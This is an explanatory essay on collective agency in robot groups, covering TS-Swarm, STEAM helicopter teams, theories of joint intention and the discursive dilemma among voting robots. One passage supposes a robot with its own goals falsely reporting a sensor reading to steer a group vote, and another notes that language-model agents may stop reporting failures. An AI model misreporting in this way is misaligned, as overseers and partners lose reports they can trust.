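A bystander can't inspect the messages between robots and has to judge them by how they look and speak. People can be more hostile towards close-knit human groups than towards diverse ones, and Fraune, Nishiwaki and colleagues (2017), in *Threatening Flocks and Mindful Snowflakes*, studied whether people react to uniform robot groups in the same way. They considered the United States and Japan because people in individualist and collectivist cultures respond differently to groups. According to the summary in *You Had Me at Hello* (Bejarano, Reig and colleagues, 2022), people viewed uniform robot groups more negatively than single robots and found them more threatening than diverse groups, but were more willing to interact with groups than with a single robot.

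Those findings concern attitudes, but Bejarano and colleagues studied more directly how many individuals people see in a group of robots. They recruited 166 people online and made 42 short animations in which three robots behind a help desk introduce themselves. The animations varied who spoke, whether the robots said "I" or "we", how they referred to one another, and whether they shared a name and a voice. Each participant watched seven animations, described the individuals they could interact with, and rated how unified the group seemed.

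The 1,112 responses divided almost evenly. The researchers found signs of one mind behind all the bodies in 586 and of a separate mind in each body in 542, with some responses showing both. Presentation made a large difference:

| What the robots did | Average unity score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Each had its own name and voice | 54 |
| All shared a name and a voice | 80 |
| Only one spoke | 62 |
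| All spoke at once | 84 |

When the robots shared a name and a voice, they were literally one being in 27 per cent of the relationships that participants described, compared with 2 per cent when each robot had its own name and voice.

The statistical evidence for these effects looks very strong, but the 1,112 responses aren't independent because each participant gave several. The researchers who sorted the answers into categories also agreed only moderately after correcting for chance. The study tested only speech, with simple drawings, so people might count differently in a room with real robots that move together.

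More importantly, the experiment measures how people perceive agency, not agency itself. The robots were animations with no controller, so there was no correct number of minds for participants to find. With real robots, an engineer could lead people to see three minds instead of one by giving each body its own name and voice, without changing how the group makes decisions.

In earlier work that Bejarano and colleagues build on, Williams argues that the number of bodies and identities people perceive affects where they place their trust. Bejarano and Williams (2023) apply this to robots that share one identity, and note that users can't directly observe how identities and bodies are related. Someone who gets bad directions from one robot at the desk might ask the next one for a second opinion and get an answer from the same program in a different voice.

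## A robot swarm that works out a task order no robot knows

In Zhu's groups, one robot has the map of the formation and the others carry out parts of it. TS-Swarm, which Lorenzo Garattoni and Mauro Birattari published in *Science Robotics* in 2018, has no such robot. *Cognitive Abilities in Swarm Robotics* (Garattoni, 2021) explains the design in full. The robots work out the order in which they have to do three or four tasks, although none of them ever stores the whole order or any description of the problem.

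In Garattoni's example of fruit picking, a robot has to fetch a crate from a shed, fill it in an orchard and load it onto a truck. Its program covers how to do each job but not the order of the jobs. A robot that reaches the truck without a full crate fails, and the swarm has to learn the order from such failures and its successes.

### How the robots find the order

In the experiments, coloured booths stand in for the shed, the orchard and the truck. A robot performs a task by driving into the corresponding booth and waiting there. It then receives a signal showing whether it did the task at the right point in the sequence. A computer connected to the booths holds the correct order. The robots have two wheels, are 7 centimetres across, and exchange very short messages with their neighbours. They can't work out where they are in the arena.

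The robots all run the same program and start as "runners", which wander at random. The first runner to reach a booth tries the task, then stops in front of the booth and becomes its "guardian". After that, other runners enter the booth only if the guardian's message directs them to.

One guardian has succeeded because its task happens to come first. It signals for a runner to stop beside it, and other runners join one by one to form a line, spaced about 15 centimetres apart. When the line gets stuck against a wall, its last robot moves sideways and the line swings round until it meets another guardian. A new line starts there, and the lines eventually form a chain connecting all the booths. The remaining runners travel along the chain, keeping it on their left, so they pass every booth.

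Each runner counts how many tasks it has completed in the correct order. Each guardian stores the number of tasks that a runner must have completed before it may enter, and whether that number is confirmed. The guardian of the first task starts with a confirmed 0. The others start with an unconfirmed 1, since their tasks must come later. When a runner that has completed *c* tasks reaches a guardian whose number is *n*, these rules apply:

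- If *n* is confirmed, the runner enters only if *c* = *n*.
- If *n* is unconfirmed, the runner enters if *c* ≥ *n*.
- If the runner then succeeds, the guardian sets *n* to *c* and confirms it.
- If the runner fails, the guardian sets *n* to *c* + 1 and leaves it unconfirmed.

The result is like a museum trail where visitors collect a stamp in each room. The attendant at each door admits only visitors with a certain number of stamps, and nobody has a list of the rooms in order.

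### One run from start to finish

Garattoni and Birattari (2020), in *Cognitive abilities in swarm robotics*, describe a filmed run with 20 real robots. The correct order was red, green, blue. Within about 80 seconds, each booth had a guardian. The number was 0 at red and 1 at both green and blue.

The chain grew from red to blue and from there to green. After about three minutes, a runner that had completed red reached blue and tried to enter, but other robots blocked its way for almost three more minutes. When it got in, it failed, and the number at blue rose to 2. The runner had to start again from red. Later runners that had completed only red passed blue without trying it.

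One of the robots went on to green and succeeded, which confirmed the number 1 there. It turned round at the end of the chain, came back to blue with two tasks completed, and succeeded again. The swarm completed its first correct sequence after about eight and a half minutes and its tenth after 18 minutes and 25 seconds.

### How often it works

Garattoni ran the three-task version ten times in a row with 20 real robots, in a hexagonal arena with sides of 90 centimetres. A random draw set the order for each run, and the robots had 40 minutes to perform the correct sequence ten times. They managed this in nine runs. In the other run they found the order but had completed only nine sequences when time ran out. The first correct sequence took about 6 to 16 minutes.

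In a harder version, a robot learns whether an order is correct only after performing the whole sequence. The guardians build a closed loop of robots, use it to exchange messages, and assign themselves the labels *a*, *b* and *c*. The swarm then tests every possible order in turn. There are 6 orders for three tasks and 24 for four. Guardian *b* first admits runners that have completed one task. If it receives a message that this order failed, it admits runners that have completed two tasks, and after the next failure it admits those that have completed none. It never stores which tasks come before or after its own.

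| Tasks | When a robot learns of an error | Robots | Runs with ten correct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | After each task | 20, real | 9 of 10 |
| 3 | After each task | 20, simulated | 27 of 30 |
| 4 | After each task | 22, simulated | 27 of 30 |
| 3 | After a whole sequence | 25, simulated | 24 of 30 |
| 4 | After a whole sequence | 27, simulated | 20 of 30 |

The runs with three tasks had a limit of 40 minutes, while those with four had about 28 hours. The two scores of 27 therefore do not mean that four tasks are as easy as three.

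### Where the plan is

The task order is in the guardians' numbers combined with where each guardian stands. Garattoni writes that the chain both guides runners through space and encodes the order of the tasks, but the robots' physical arrangement doesn't show the order by itself. In the filmed run, the chain went from red to blue to green, while the correct order was red, green, blue. If someone swapped the numbers at green and blue, runners would try blue second, although no robot had moved. The numbers aren't enough by themselves either, because a 1 means "green comes second" only if the robot that stores it stands in front of the green booth.

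Breakdowns support this account. At least one runner broke down in six of the ten runs with real robots, and this caused no problems in five of those six. But Garattoni acknowledges that the swarm can't complete its mission without every guardian, since each stores a piece of the order that no other robot has.

Garattoni also claims that the swarm finds the order without relying on representations of its environment. This seems too strong. No robot represents the whole order, but a guardian's number represents the position of one task in the sequence, and it can be wrong until a runner's failure corrects it.

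The designers supplied the goal, the rules and the number of tasks, and in the harder version they also fixed the method for going through all the possible orders. But they did not write the correct order into the robots' program, and could not have done so, because the draw set it anew for each run. Garattoni and Birattari wanted the swarm to find the right order and repeat it, and the swarm found that the order was red, green, blue. The goal therefore came from the designers, but the pl​an came from the swarm and did not exist only in the designers' heads.

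The swarm had to find and remember the order itself, even though the computer behind the booths already had it, because the computer sent the robots only a verdict on each attempt. With real crates and fruit, no computer would be necessary, since a robot can't fill a crate that it doesn't have.

Another possibility is that the swarm has no plan, only a process that observers describe as one. This is true of the first few minutes. Until the failure at blue, the guardians' numbers left open whether green or blue came second, so the swarm didn't contain a complete order. No part of the swarm compares possible orders before the runners try them, either. Garattoni classifies the process as reinforcement learning, or learning from success and failure, which many people would not call planning.

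But the result works as a plan. The stored numbers determine where each runner goes next, and they persist from one sequence to the next. A person who learned a route by taking wrong turns knows it as well as someone who learned it from a map. So from about the eighth minute of the filmed run, the swarm had a plan, which it stored in three pieces.

### Swarms that get their plan from outside

Other swarms without a leader follow a plan that people give them. In *Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm*, Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal (2014) got small robots called Kilobots to assemble into flat shapes. The researchers choose the shape, and every robot stores a description of it. Each robot communicates only with robots within about three times its own diameter. A few robots mark the starting point, and the others travel along the edge of the growing shape until they reach a suitable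 place. According to Popular Science's *1,024 Robots Self-Assemble Into Any Shape You Want*, 1,024 Kilobots need 12 hours to make a shape.

TERMES, also from 2014, is a team of climbing robots that build with bricks, much as termites build mounds. A user specifies the finished structure, and a separate program converts it into traffic rules for the robots. According to Garattoni, the robots use these rules together with a stored model of the structure.

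The Kilobots, the TERMES robots and TS-Swarm all coordinate locally, so we can't tell from the lack of a central controller who supplied the plan. The Kilobots and TERMES robots only have to work out who goes where. Rubenstein said in National Geographic's *a swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots* that he would eventually like robots that reach a body of water and form a bridge without first receiving a picture of one. Such a swarm would go further than TS-Swarm in one respect, because it would have to recognise what needs doing, whereas TS-Swarm gets its tasks from its designers.

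### Coordination without intention

Even if TS-Swarm has a plan, it may not intend anything. Water running downhill also hits dead ends, and the channel it cuts guides the water that follows, but nobody thinks a river intends to reach the sea. On this view, the guardians' numbers guide the swarm as a channel guides water, only in a more elaborate way.

A defender of Dennett's intentional stance would reply that treating the swarm as an agent helps us predict what it will do. After the failure at blue, a spectator can treat the swarm as believing that blue does not come second, and predict that runners with one completed task will go past the blue booth. Those runners never failed at blue themselves, so their own histories don't explain why they go past it. Someone who knew every guardian's number and every runner's count could make the same prediction, but the spectator needs much less information.

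A swarm can look like a single agent without having found a plan of its own. Radhika Nagpal, one of the researchers behind the Kilobots, says in the Kavli Foundation's *A Self-Organizing Thousand-Robot Swarm* that at some level "you just see the collective as an entity to itself". People supplied the target shape of the swarm she is describing.

TS-Swarm meets only half of Bratman's requirement that an agent keep to its plan but be able to give it up. The swarm keeps to the order it has found without working it out again for each sequence, but it can't give that order up because a guardian never revises a confirmed number. If the correct order changed to red, blue, green halfway through a run, runner after runner would skip blue and fail at green.

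*From simple rules to quasi intentionality* (Sarosiek, 2025) proposes "quasi intentionality" as a category between simple regulation and conscious intention. A system has it if it is organised as though it had a purpose but has no central representation of one. The signs are anticipation (it acts before a disturbance), adaptation (it changes its approach over repeated rounds) and retention (it keeps or restores patterns that worked).

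Sarosiek looked for these signs in simulated ants, based on a species that builds barriers from pine needles. Each ant perceives only the cells within a radius of three and is more likely to drop a needle where others already lie. A spot that keeps its needles for ten time steps becomes 20 per cent more attractive. The simulation halved the structure everywhere at regular intervals. Across 300 runs, the barriers before and after a disturbance overlapped by 80 per cent on average, and a measure of their stability rose about ninefold between early and late rounds. The evidence for anticipation was weak and fell short of her own threshold.

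Even the evidence for retention is weaker than it sounds, since halving a barrier leaves half of it in place. Ants that built at a constant rate would also be building just before every disturbance, even if they anticipated nothing. Sarosiek acknowledges that she did not calibrate the model against data from real ants, and that different mechanisms could produce the same signs. She suggests testing whether the reconstruction collapses when successful spots are no longer attractive.

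Her model is still useful for asking where a swarm's memory is stored. The attractiveness is a property of the ground, so new ants could replace all the old ones and continue the same barrier, whereas replacing all the guardians in TS-Swarm with new robots would lose the order. But although the barrier guides the ants, it isn't a plan, because it doesn't specify a sequence of steps.

TS-Swarm adapts after failures and retains what it has learned. It also shows a modest form of anticipation when a runner skips a booth where it would have failed. Sarosiek's term therefore seems to fit both systems, and it doesn't distinguish a swarm that has found a plan from one that keeps building where it has built before.

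### Later swarms

Later research bears on TS-Swarm's inability to revise a settled task order. Garattoni reports that Prasetyo and colleagues (2019) studied swarms that choose between options whose quality can suddenly change. They compared a method that uses "stubborn" robots, which keep their opinion, with one in which robots sometimes switch opinion spontaneously. Swarms could adapt to the change with either method. A swarm that could revise its task order in a similar way would come closer to having an intention in Bratman's sense.

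In Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich's language-model system, the robots' program can gain new rules during a mission, which weakens the claim that the plan is in the designers' heads. But those rules reach the other robots through the brain unit, so the system doesn't show that a swarm without a central controller could rewrite its own rules.

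## Robot teams built on joint commitments and shared plans

In the 1990s, computer scientists designed teams in which every member stores the team's goal, a list of its partners and rules about what to tell them. They did so because agents can have the same goal, know that they do, and still fail as a team. The robots in TS-Swarm, by contrast, store neither the task order nor any description of the swarm.

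### Two drivers who lose each other

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers act at the same time and coordinate through signs and rules but are not a team. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, had already described what goes wrong in a convoy when the drivers have only matching private goals.

Anna drives ahead and Ben follows until he knows his way home. Each intends this and knows that the other does too. The philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed roughly this model of joint intention in 1988. But if Anna realises that she doesn't know where Ben lives, she has to give up her intention to lead him there, and nothing in the agreement stops her from speeding away. If Ben recognises a street and knows his way home from there, he can pull over.

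The convoy can break up even if neither of these things happens, because both drivers know that they could. When Anna makes a turn, Ben may wrongly conclude that she can no longer lead him. When Ben stops with engine trouble, Anna may conclude that he knows the way. Even if Anna is ready to stop whenever Ben does, he will hesitate to stop if he doesn't know that.

### The joint persistent goal

Levesque and colleagues start with a single agent. The agent has a persistent goal if it believes something isn't yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes the thing has come true or never will, or until its reason for wanting it is gone.

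The obvious way to extend this to two agents, replacing belief with mutual belief, leads to a contradiction. Two agents mutually believe something when each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on. Suppose Ben privately discovers that the goal is impossible. He has to drop it, so he and Anna no longer have a mutual goal. But the definition requires them to keep the goal until they mutually believe that it is impossible, and Anna doesn't know yet.

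The final definition allows for private discoveries. Two agents have a joint persistent goal to bring about *p*, for a reason *q*, if:

1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both want *p* to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that it never will be, or that *q* no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has *p* as a "weak goal".

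An agent has a weak goal if it still wants to achieve *p*, or if it has found out that *p* is achieved or impossible and wants to make this mutually known. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) includes a further case in its definition, where the agent has to tell the others that the goal has become irrelevant. So Ben has to signal when he recognises his street, Anna when she realises she is lost, and either of them if a phone call makes the trip pointless.

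Strictly speaking, the joint goal ends when Ben recognises the street, because he no longer wants Anna to lead him, but he is still committed to telling her. Anna has to keep leading even if she suspects that he has given up. She may waste some effort, but she can rely on him to tell her. If each driver quit at the first suspicion, the convoy would soon break up.

Two agents have a joint intention when they have a joint persistent goal to do something together while mutually believing, throughout, that they are doing it. This doesn't commit either agent to doing its part regardless of the other. If two people intend to lift a piano together and one hurts his back, the other has no reason to keep lifting his end.

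The definition assumes that agents can always reach mutual belief, which is hard to guarantee over a radio link. A sender who gets no reply can't tell whether the message arrived, and a recipient who replies can't tell whether the reply arrived without a further reply. The definition also assumes trust. If Anna suspects that Ben doesn't share the goal, they have no joint commitment, even if Ben believes they have one.

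### A complete plan that no robot knows in full

A joint goal doesn't tell a team how to reach it, and members who pursue it in different ways can undo one another's work. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus dealt with the planning side in their theory of SharedPlans (1996). It doesn't use a joint mental state. Instead, each member has ordinary intentions to do things, plus intentions *that* something happen, such as that a partner succeed at her task. In Tambe's summary, a group has a full SharedPlan to do something if:

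1. The members mutually believe that each of them intends that the group do it.
2. They mutually believe in the same recipe, or list of steps.
3. For each step, some member or subgroup has a complete plan of its own. The others believe that it has one and intend that it succeed, but they needn't know how it will do the step.

Suppose three robots have to move a crate from a locked basement to a roof terrace. All three store the same recipe, which is to unlock the basement, fetch the crate and take it up. Only the first robot knows the door code, only the second knows how to hold the crate, which is heavier on one side, and only the third knows how to operate the goods lift. Each knows which robot is responsible for each step and believes that robot can do it. The second also intends that the first succeed, so it doesn't park in front of the door.

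The plan is complete because, for every step, some robot can fill in the details, though no robot has the whole plan in its own memory. Each of these three robots has a record of what the whole plan is for and where to find the missing parts. The guardians in TS-Swarm also hold one piece each, but they have no record of a larger plan to which the pieces belong.

Now the first robot finds that somebody has changed the code. If it had only a private goal, it could give up and return to its charger while the other two waited forever. A joint persistent goal requires it to tell them. Under SharedPlans, the robot sends the same message, but after more reasoning. It intends that the group deliver the crate, sees that the others can't do their steps without knowing about the door, and so tells them. Perhaps the third robot knows that the lift has a second entrance to the basement. Until the three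 agree on a new recipe and on who does what, they have only a partial SharedPlan, which Grosz and Kraus consider normal for a team at work.

### STEAM and the helicopters that waited

Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork*, complains that the definitions are too far from a working system, but Milind Tambe had built a working system six years earlier, though only in simulation. Hoffman also complains that the definitions add nothing to the everyday idea of acting together. This seems too harsh, because the everyday idea fails in the convoy example.

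Tambe's group programmed helicopter pilots for a military training simulator. In one type of mission, a company of up to eight helicopters flies to a holding point, waits while one or two scouts inspect the battle position, then moves forward and attacks. Each pilot ran on its own copy of the software, and the programmers wrote specific rules for coordination, such as that a scout reports when it has finished. This worked with two or three pilots. In larger exercises in 1995 and 1996, the teams broke down in ways nobody had planned for:

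- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.
- In another exercise, only a scout reached the holding point. It inspected the battle position anyway, then waited for a company that no longer existed.
- One pilot processed its orders before the others and flew off alone.
- The commander broke off an engagement and went home without telling its company.
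- Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, but the company failed to infer that the mission was over.

The programmers could have added a rule for each failure, but only after it had happened. So Tambe gave the pilots a general model of teamwork, called STEAM, which builds a hierarchy of joint intentions much like a SharedPlan.

STEAM marks certain activities, such as "engage the enemy", as team activities. Before the pilots begin one, the leader broadcasts a request, and repeats it if it receives no answer in time. Each of the others confirms in turn, and the joint intention exists only when all have confirmed. Each pilot keeps its own copy of a "team state", a record of the team's mutual beliefs, and can end a team activity only by updating this record for everybody. A pilot that spots tanks on the route therefore broadcasts that the company must abandon the flight plan, rather than swerving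 away alone, and adds the tanks' position so the others can get round them.

The pilots also store how the team's success depends on each role. Scouting requires both the scouts and the helicopters that wait for them, so losing either makes it impossible. If the leader of a company flying in formation crashes, another pilot can volunteer to replace it, but only after checking that it isn't already indispensable elsewhere. If no one can fill the gap, the company goes home together.

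Constant announcements would overload the radio and could give the company away to an enemy. A pilot therefore announces the end of a team activity only if

*τ* × *C*<sub>mt</sub> > *C*<sub>c</sub>

where *τ* is the probability that the others don't already know, *C*<sub>mt</sub> is the cost of the resulting confusion and *C*<sub>c</sub> is the cost of the message. In good visibility, pilots don't report passing a landmark, since everyone can see it and a misunderstanding would do little harm. They do report tanks. The others have probably seen them too, but the cost would be high if they hadn't.

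Tambe tested three versions of a four-helicopter company under six sets of conditions, including poor visibility and a higher penalty for sending messages. A "balanced" team followed the rule above, a "cautious" team always communicated, and a "reckless" team sent a message only when silence would seriously harm the mission. The balanced and cautious teams completed their missions under all six conditions, but the cautious team needed 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team never completed the mission. Under normal conditions, it got stuck on the way to the battle position because it did not send one message. In a different mission, to escort transport helicopters, a reckless team succeeded with one or two messages but failed when Tambe made the transports arrive late.

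The model also transferred to new tasks. The transport mission used all 283 of STEAM's rules, with no new coordination rules. A simulated football team used only 110, partly because its players had trouble recognising when a teammate had failed.

These results support the duty to inform better than they support STEAM as a whole. All three teams ran on STEAM, so the comparison shows what happens when pilots with joint commitments communicate too little, but not how they compare with pilots who have no such commitments. Tambe explains how STEAM deals with each failure on his list, including the five above, but he doesn't report how often teams failed before and after. He mentions about ten large military exercises in which expert human pilots judged the STEAM teams favourably. Those experts also defined the missions, so the STEAM pilots' goals came from people even when they worked out the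 next step themselves.

### Four accounts of acting together

STEAM pilots have joint intentions as Levesque and colleagues define them. Whether these amount to a shared intention depends on which philosophical account is right. The standard examples of shared intention, which Butterfill (2016) lists in *Joint Action*, are painting a house together (Michael Bratman), preparing a hollandaise sauce together (John Searle), and going for a walk together (Margaret Gilbert).

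Searle holds that each person has an intention of the form "we intend", and that it can't be reduced to intentions of the form "I intend". *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* quotes him as calling this "a biologically primitive phenomenon". On a literal reading, that excludes robots. Yet a STEAM pilot comes close to the form Searle describes. When it selects "engage the enemy", its software labels the team as the agent that is to carry out the activity, so one pilot's memory holds a state whose subject is "we". Someone who thinks the form matters more than the biology could accept this as a we-intention.

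Tuomela also attributes we-intentions to individuals, but he bases them on agreement. STEAM's exchange of request and confirmation looks like an agreement until there is a dispute. A pilot that would have chosen a different activity then adopts the leader's choice, because Tambe left negotiation for later work.

Bratman explains acting together in terms of ordinary intentions. Each partner intends that they act together, and intends this to happen through the other's intention as well as their own. Their plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. To show what goes wrong without these conditions, Bratman imagines that you and I each intend that we go to New York together, but you plan to force me into the boot of your car at gunpoint. We might both arrive, but you would have bypassed my intention instead of relying on it. Blomberg, in *Intentional cooperation*, likewise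 takes it as a minimum that partners can't physically force one another to do things their way.

A robot team could satisfy this account more easily than the others, if its members have intentions at all. Grosz and Kraus say SharedPlans has the features Bratman requires. STEAM pilots are also better candidates for individual intentions than the table-carrying team's planner, which plans from scratch with each new picture. A pilot keeps to a team activity until a specified condition ends it, and won't take on a new role that conflicts with an indispensable one. That is much like the filter in the machine Bratman and his colleagues designed in 1988.

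Gilbert's joint commitment is more demanding. If two people set out on a walk and both privately lose interest, she thinks they still jointly intend to finish it until one of them says so. For Levesque and colleagues, they no longer do, because a joint goal also requires each member to be committed. For Gilbert, partners also owe each other something, so if one walker strides off without a word, the other is entitled to rebuke them. If a STEAM pilot fails to report, its partners can detect the fault, but they are not entitled to rebuke it. Robots can follow the rules of a Gilbert-style commitment without being bound by it in her sense.

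### Lifting a piano with a robot

Seumas Miller (no relation to Tuomela's co-author as far as the theory goes) offers an account with robots in mind. In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (Miller, 2025), he defines a joint action as two or more individual actions that aim at one "collective end". If two people lift a piano onto a truck:

1. Each intentionally does his part.
2. Each does his part if, and only if, he believes that the other does his.
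3. Each does it to get the piano onto the truck.
4. Both truly and mutually believe that both are doing their parts.
5. Both truly and mutually believe that conditions 2 and 3 hold.

A collective end requires agents to have the same end and to depend on each other to achieve it. Two removal men loading a piano onto a truck depend on each other because neither can load it alone. Two soldiers firing at a drone that either could destroy alone have the same end, but neither depends on the other.

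Miller denies that two robots could perform this joint action, because he thinks they lack intentions and beliefs. They can perform a "joint doing", in which both lift, adjust to each other and serve the same programmed function. When a person and a robot lift the piano together, the person's action is paired with the robot's doing. Getting the piano onto the truck both achieves the person's end and fulfils the robot's function.

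This treatment depends heavily on Miller's view of the mind. He reserves beliefs and intentions for agents that could in principle be conscious of them. Dennett would attribute both to the robot if that made its behaviour predictable, which would remove most of the difference between an action and a doing. Miller also stresses that people choose a robot's ultimate ends. This is relevant to his further claim that robots can't fill institutional roles, such as police officer, which involve moral rights and duties. It doesn't affect his five conditions, which don't require the partners to have chosen their end. Removal men, for example, lift pianos that their employer tells them to lift.

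In Miller's description of the two robots, neither directs the other. The table team doesn't fit this description because its followers obey a leader, and a STEAM company with a commander fits it only partly. Miller is less strict about people, and allows that some actions under a superior's authority may still be joint.

The convoy raises a more practical problem, which is that Miller's conditions don't require a robot to warn its partner when it stops doing its part. Suppose the robot's grip sensor fails and it lowers its end of the piano without warning. The person still believes it is lifting, so she could be hurt. Miller's conditions explain why the two are no longer acting jointly, since condition 4 no longer holds, but a joint persistent goal would also give the robot a duty to warn her. That duty makes it more useful to someone building the robot, though the lack of one is no objection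 to Miller's conditions as a definition. The duty also protects the person whether or not the robot has real intentions.

Miller holds that if the piano hurts her anyway, only the robot's operators, designers and owner can be accountable, because a robot can't recognise moral considerations or justify what it did. But ruling out the robot doesn't show that any of these people was at fault, and the same is true of Radanliev's argument about Talos.

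### Sharing an intention without becoming one agent

In the theory of Levesque and colleagues, a group's mental states ultimately reduce to those of its members, and a pair can't be jointly committed to anything unless each of them is committed to it. Cohen and Levesque write that a convoy "acts more like a single agent" with goals "over and above the individual ones", but in this theory Anna and Ben don't create a third agent by forming one. A description of what they want, what they believe about each other and what they have to signal already covers every attitude the convoy has.

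Several agents can share an intention without forming another agent. Bratman and Miller would agree, and Philip Pettit denies that a plan for coordinating people is enough to make them an agent. Gilbert is harder to place, since Miller reads her as attributing some attitudes to the group itself. Blomberg distinguishes the intentions people share when they cooperate from larger entities such as corporations and political parties.

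A STEAM company's mission can continue after its leader crashes. Every surviving pilot already had the commitment before the crash, and the substitute only takes over a role. The continued mission therefore doesn't show that the commitment belongs to the company, as a defender of the single-agent model could argue. The company also has no memory apart from the copies that its pilots keep. Mathews's ten connected robots are much closer to a single agent, since their information feeds into one decision and the separate units have no commitments to one another.

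This affects who can be answerable. If eight pilots shared an intention to attack and hit the wrong village, there would be no ninth party, "the company", to blame. We would have to consider the responsibility of each pilot, and of the people who gave the orders and wrote the software.

Some philosophers want an account of acting jointly that doesn't begin with shared intentions. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, base theirs on collective goals. The robots in TS-Swarm could more easily qualify as acting jointly under an account of this kind. They repeatedly complete a sequence, although none of them has an attitude towards the swarm.

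### Language models and common task lists

The two recent robot teams that use language models, Zhu's from 2025 and Chen's from 2026, don't keep explicit joint commitments. Chen's followers aren't required to report a missed command. Under a joint commitment, each robot that Zhu's group left behind would have had to announce that it couldn't continue. STEAM's round of confirmations might also have reduced the uneven starts that made Chen's separate planners fail.

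Programmers can also give language-model agents a common task list, from which each agent takes a job and marks it as done. The list works like the recipe in a SharedPlan, since every agent can see the steps and who has taken each one. But the agents are jointly committed only if any agent that gives up on a job, or finds it pointless, has to tell the others. Otherwise the job can stay marked "in progress" while the others wait, as the helicopters waited for their crashed scout. A prompt could require agents to report this, but models like the one Sen Sharma and colleagues studied might stop following the instruction just when something goes wrong.

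## Three robots that vote: a group judgment no member holds

Tambe's helicopter company has no attitudes beyond those of its pilots, but the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups can hold a judgment that none of their members holds. An invented example shows how.

Three robots control a valve on a pipe that carries cooling water to a tank. They have to shut the valve if the pipe is leaking, the backup pump is running and the tank is cool enough to go without water for a minute. If any of these conditions fails, they have to leave it open. Each robot inspects the plant with its own sensors and reaches its own conclusion:

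| | Pipe leaking? | Backup pump running? | Tank cool enough? | Shut the valve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Robot B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Robot C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each robot reasons correctly from its own readings, and all three conclude that the valve should stay open. But each condition is accepted by two of the three robots. If the control system takes a majority vote on each condition and applies the rule to the results, it shuts the valve, even though every robot concluded that it should stay open.

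### The discursive dilemma

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge accepts only that there was a contract, another accepts only that the defendant's conduct would have broken one, and the third accepts both. The defendant wins by two votes to one if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on the two issues separately.

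List and Pettit also describe three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Their votes follow the same pattern as the robots'. Each worker rejects a different reason for the sacrifice, so all three oppose it, even though a majority accepts each reason.

If a group lets the majority settle every question, its judgments may contradict one another. To keep them consistent, the group sometimes has to overrule a majority.

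The robots' unanimous conclusion may be wrong. Suppose each robot is right about each condition nine times out of ten, their errors are independent, and each condition had an even chance of holding before they looked. Two votes against one then make each condition 90 per cent likely. The probability that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so the valve should probably be shut. Each robot reaches the opposite conclusion because it relies on a reading that the other two contradict. Leaving the valve open could still be safer if shutting it by mistake would burst the tank.

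### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is not the only method with this problem. List and Pettit consider every possible rule for turning the judgments of two or more members into judgments of the group. The members judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation, "not both P and Q". The group's judgments have to meet three standards:

- **Completeness:** for every proposition on the list, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation.
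- **Consistency:** it never accepts both.
- **Deductive closure:** it accepts every proposition on the list that follows from others it accepts.

The rule itself has to meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** it works for any combination of judgments, provided that each member's own judgments meet the three standards.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if members swap their judgments with one another.
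- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no rule can meet all three conditions and always produce judgments that meet all three standards.

The general proof covers groups of any size, but a short argument is enough for three robots. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat two propositions alike if they have the same number of supporters. Suppose Robot A accepts both P and Q, Robot B accepts only P, and Robot C accepts only Q. Then P, Q, and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, but it has rejected P.

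This argument applies to more than majority voting. A rule that requires two-thirds of the votes, or all of them, also meets the three conditions and therefore fails.

Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit acknowledge that it is demanding. It requires the control system to treat "the pipe is leaking" and "we should shut the valve" in the same way. An engineer could reasonably object that the robots' sensors can detect a leak, whereas the robots have to work out whether to shut the valve.

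### Ways round the theorem

A group that drops systematicity can vote on the conditions and derive its conclusion from the results. This method produces consistent judgments as long as the conditions are logically independent. In the example, it shuts the valve. But it also gives any robot that cares about the outcome a reason to misreport. If Robot A falsely denies that the pipe is leaking, that condition fails by two votes to one and the valve stays open, as A thinks it should. A simple sensor has no such motive, but a robot with its own goals might.

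A group can instead drop anonymity and give one member the final say, on everything or only when the votes conflict. List and Pettit observe that company directors have such a role, though shareholders can revolt.

A group doesn't need universal domain if its members' views are similar enough. If an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it, then the member in the middle agrees with the majority on every question. The group's judgments are therefore as consistent as that member's. The valve robots can't be arranged this way, because each of the three conditions has a different lone dissenter, who would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

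The robots could make their judgments more alike by sharing their readings. If they trust one another's sensors as much as their own, each should come to accept all three conditions and vote to shut the valve. Every robot would then hold the group's judgment. But sharing readings won't help if the robots agree on the temperature and disagree about how hot is too hot.

A group can also give up completeness and take no view where its members disagree. If the valve robots required unanimity, they would agree to leave the valve open without a common view on any of the conditions.

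Conflicts can also build up over time. A political party might promise tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June, then have to decide in September whether to cut other spending. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) proposes that a group check each new vote against its earlier ones. If they conflict, the members identify the smallest set of votes that can't all stand and reject at least one, which may be the latest or an earlier one. The robots could respond to a conflict by measuring the tank's temperature again. If no member gives way, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

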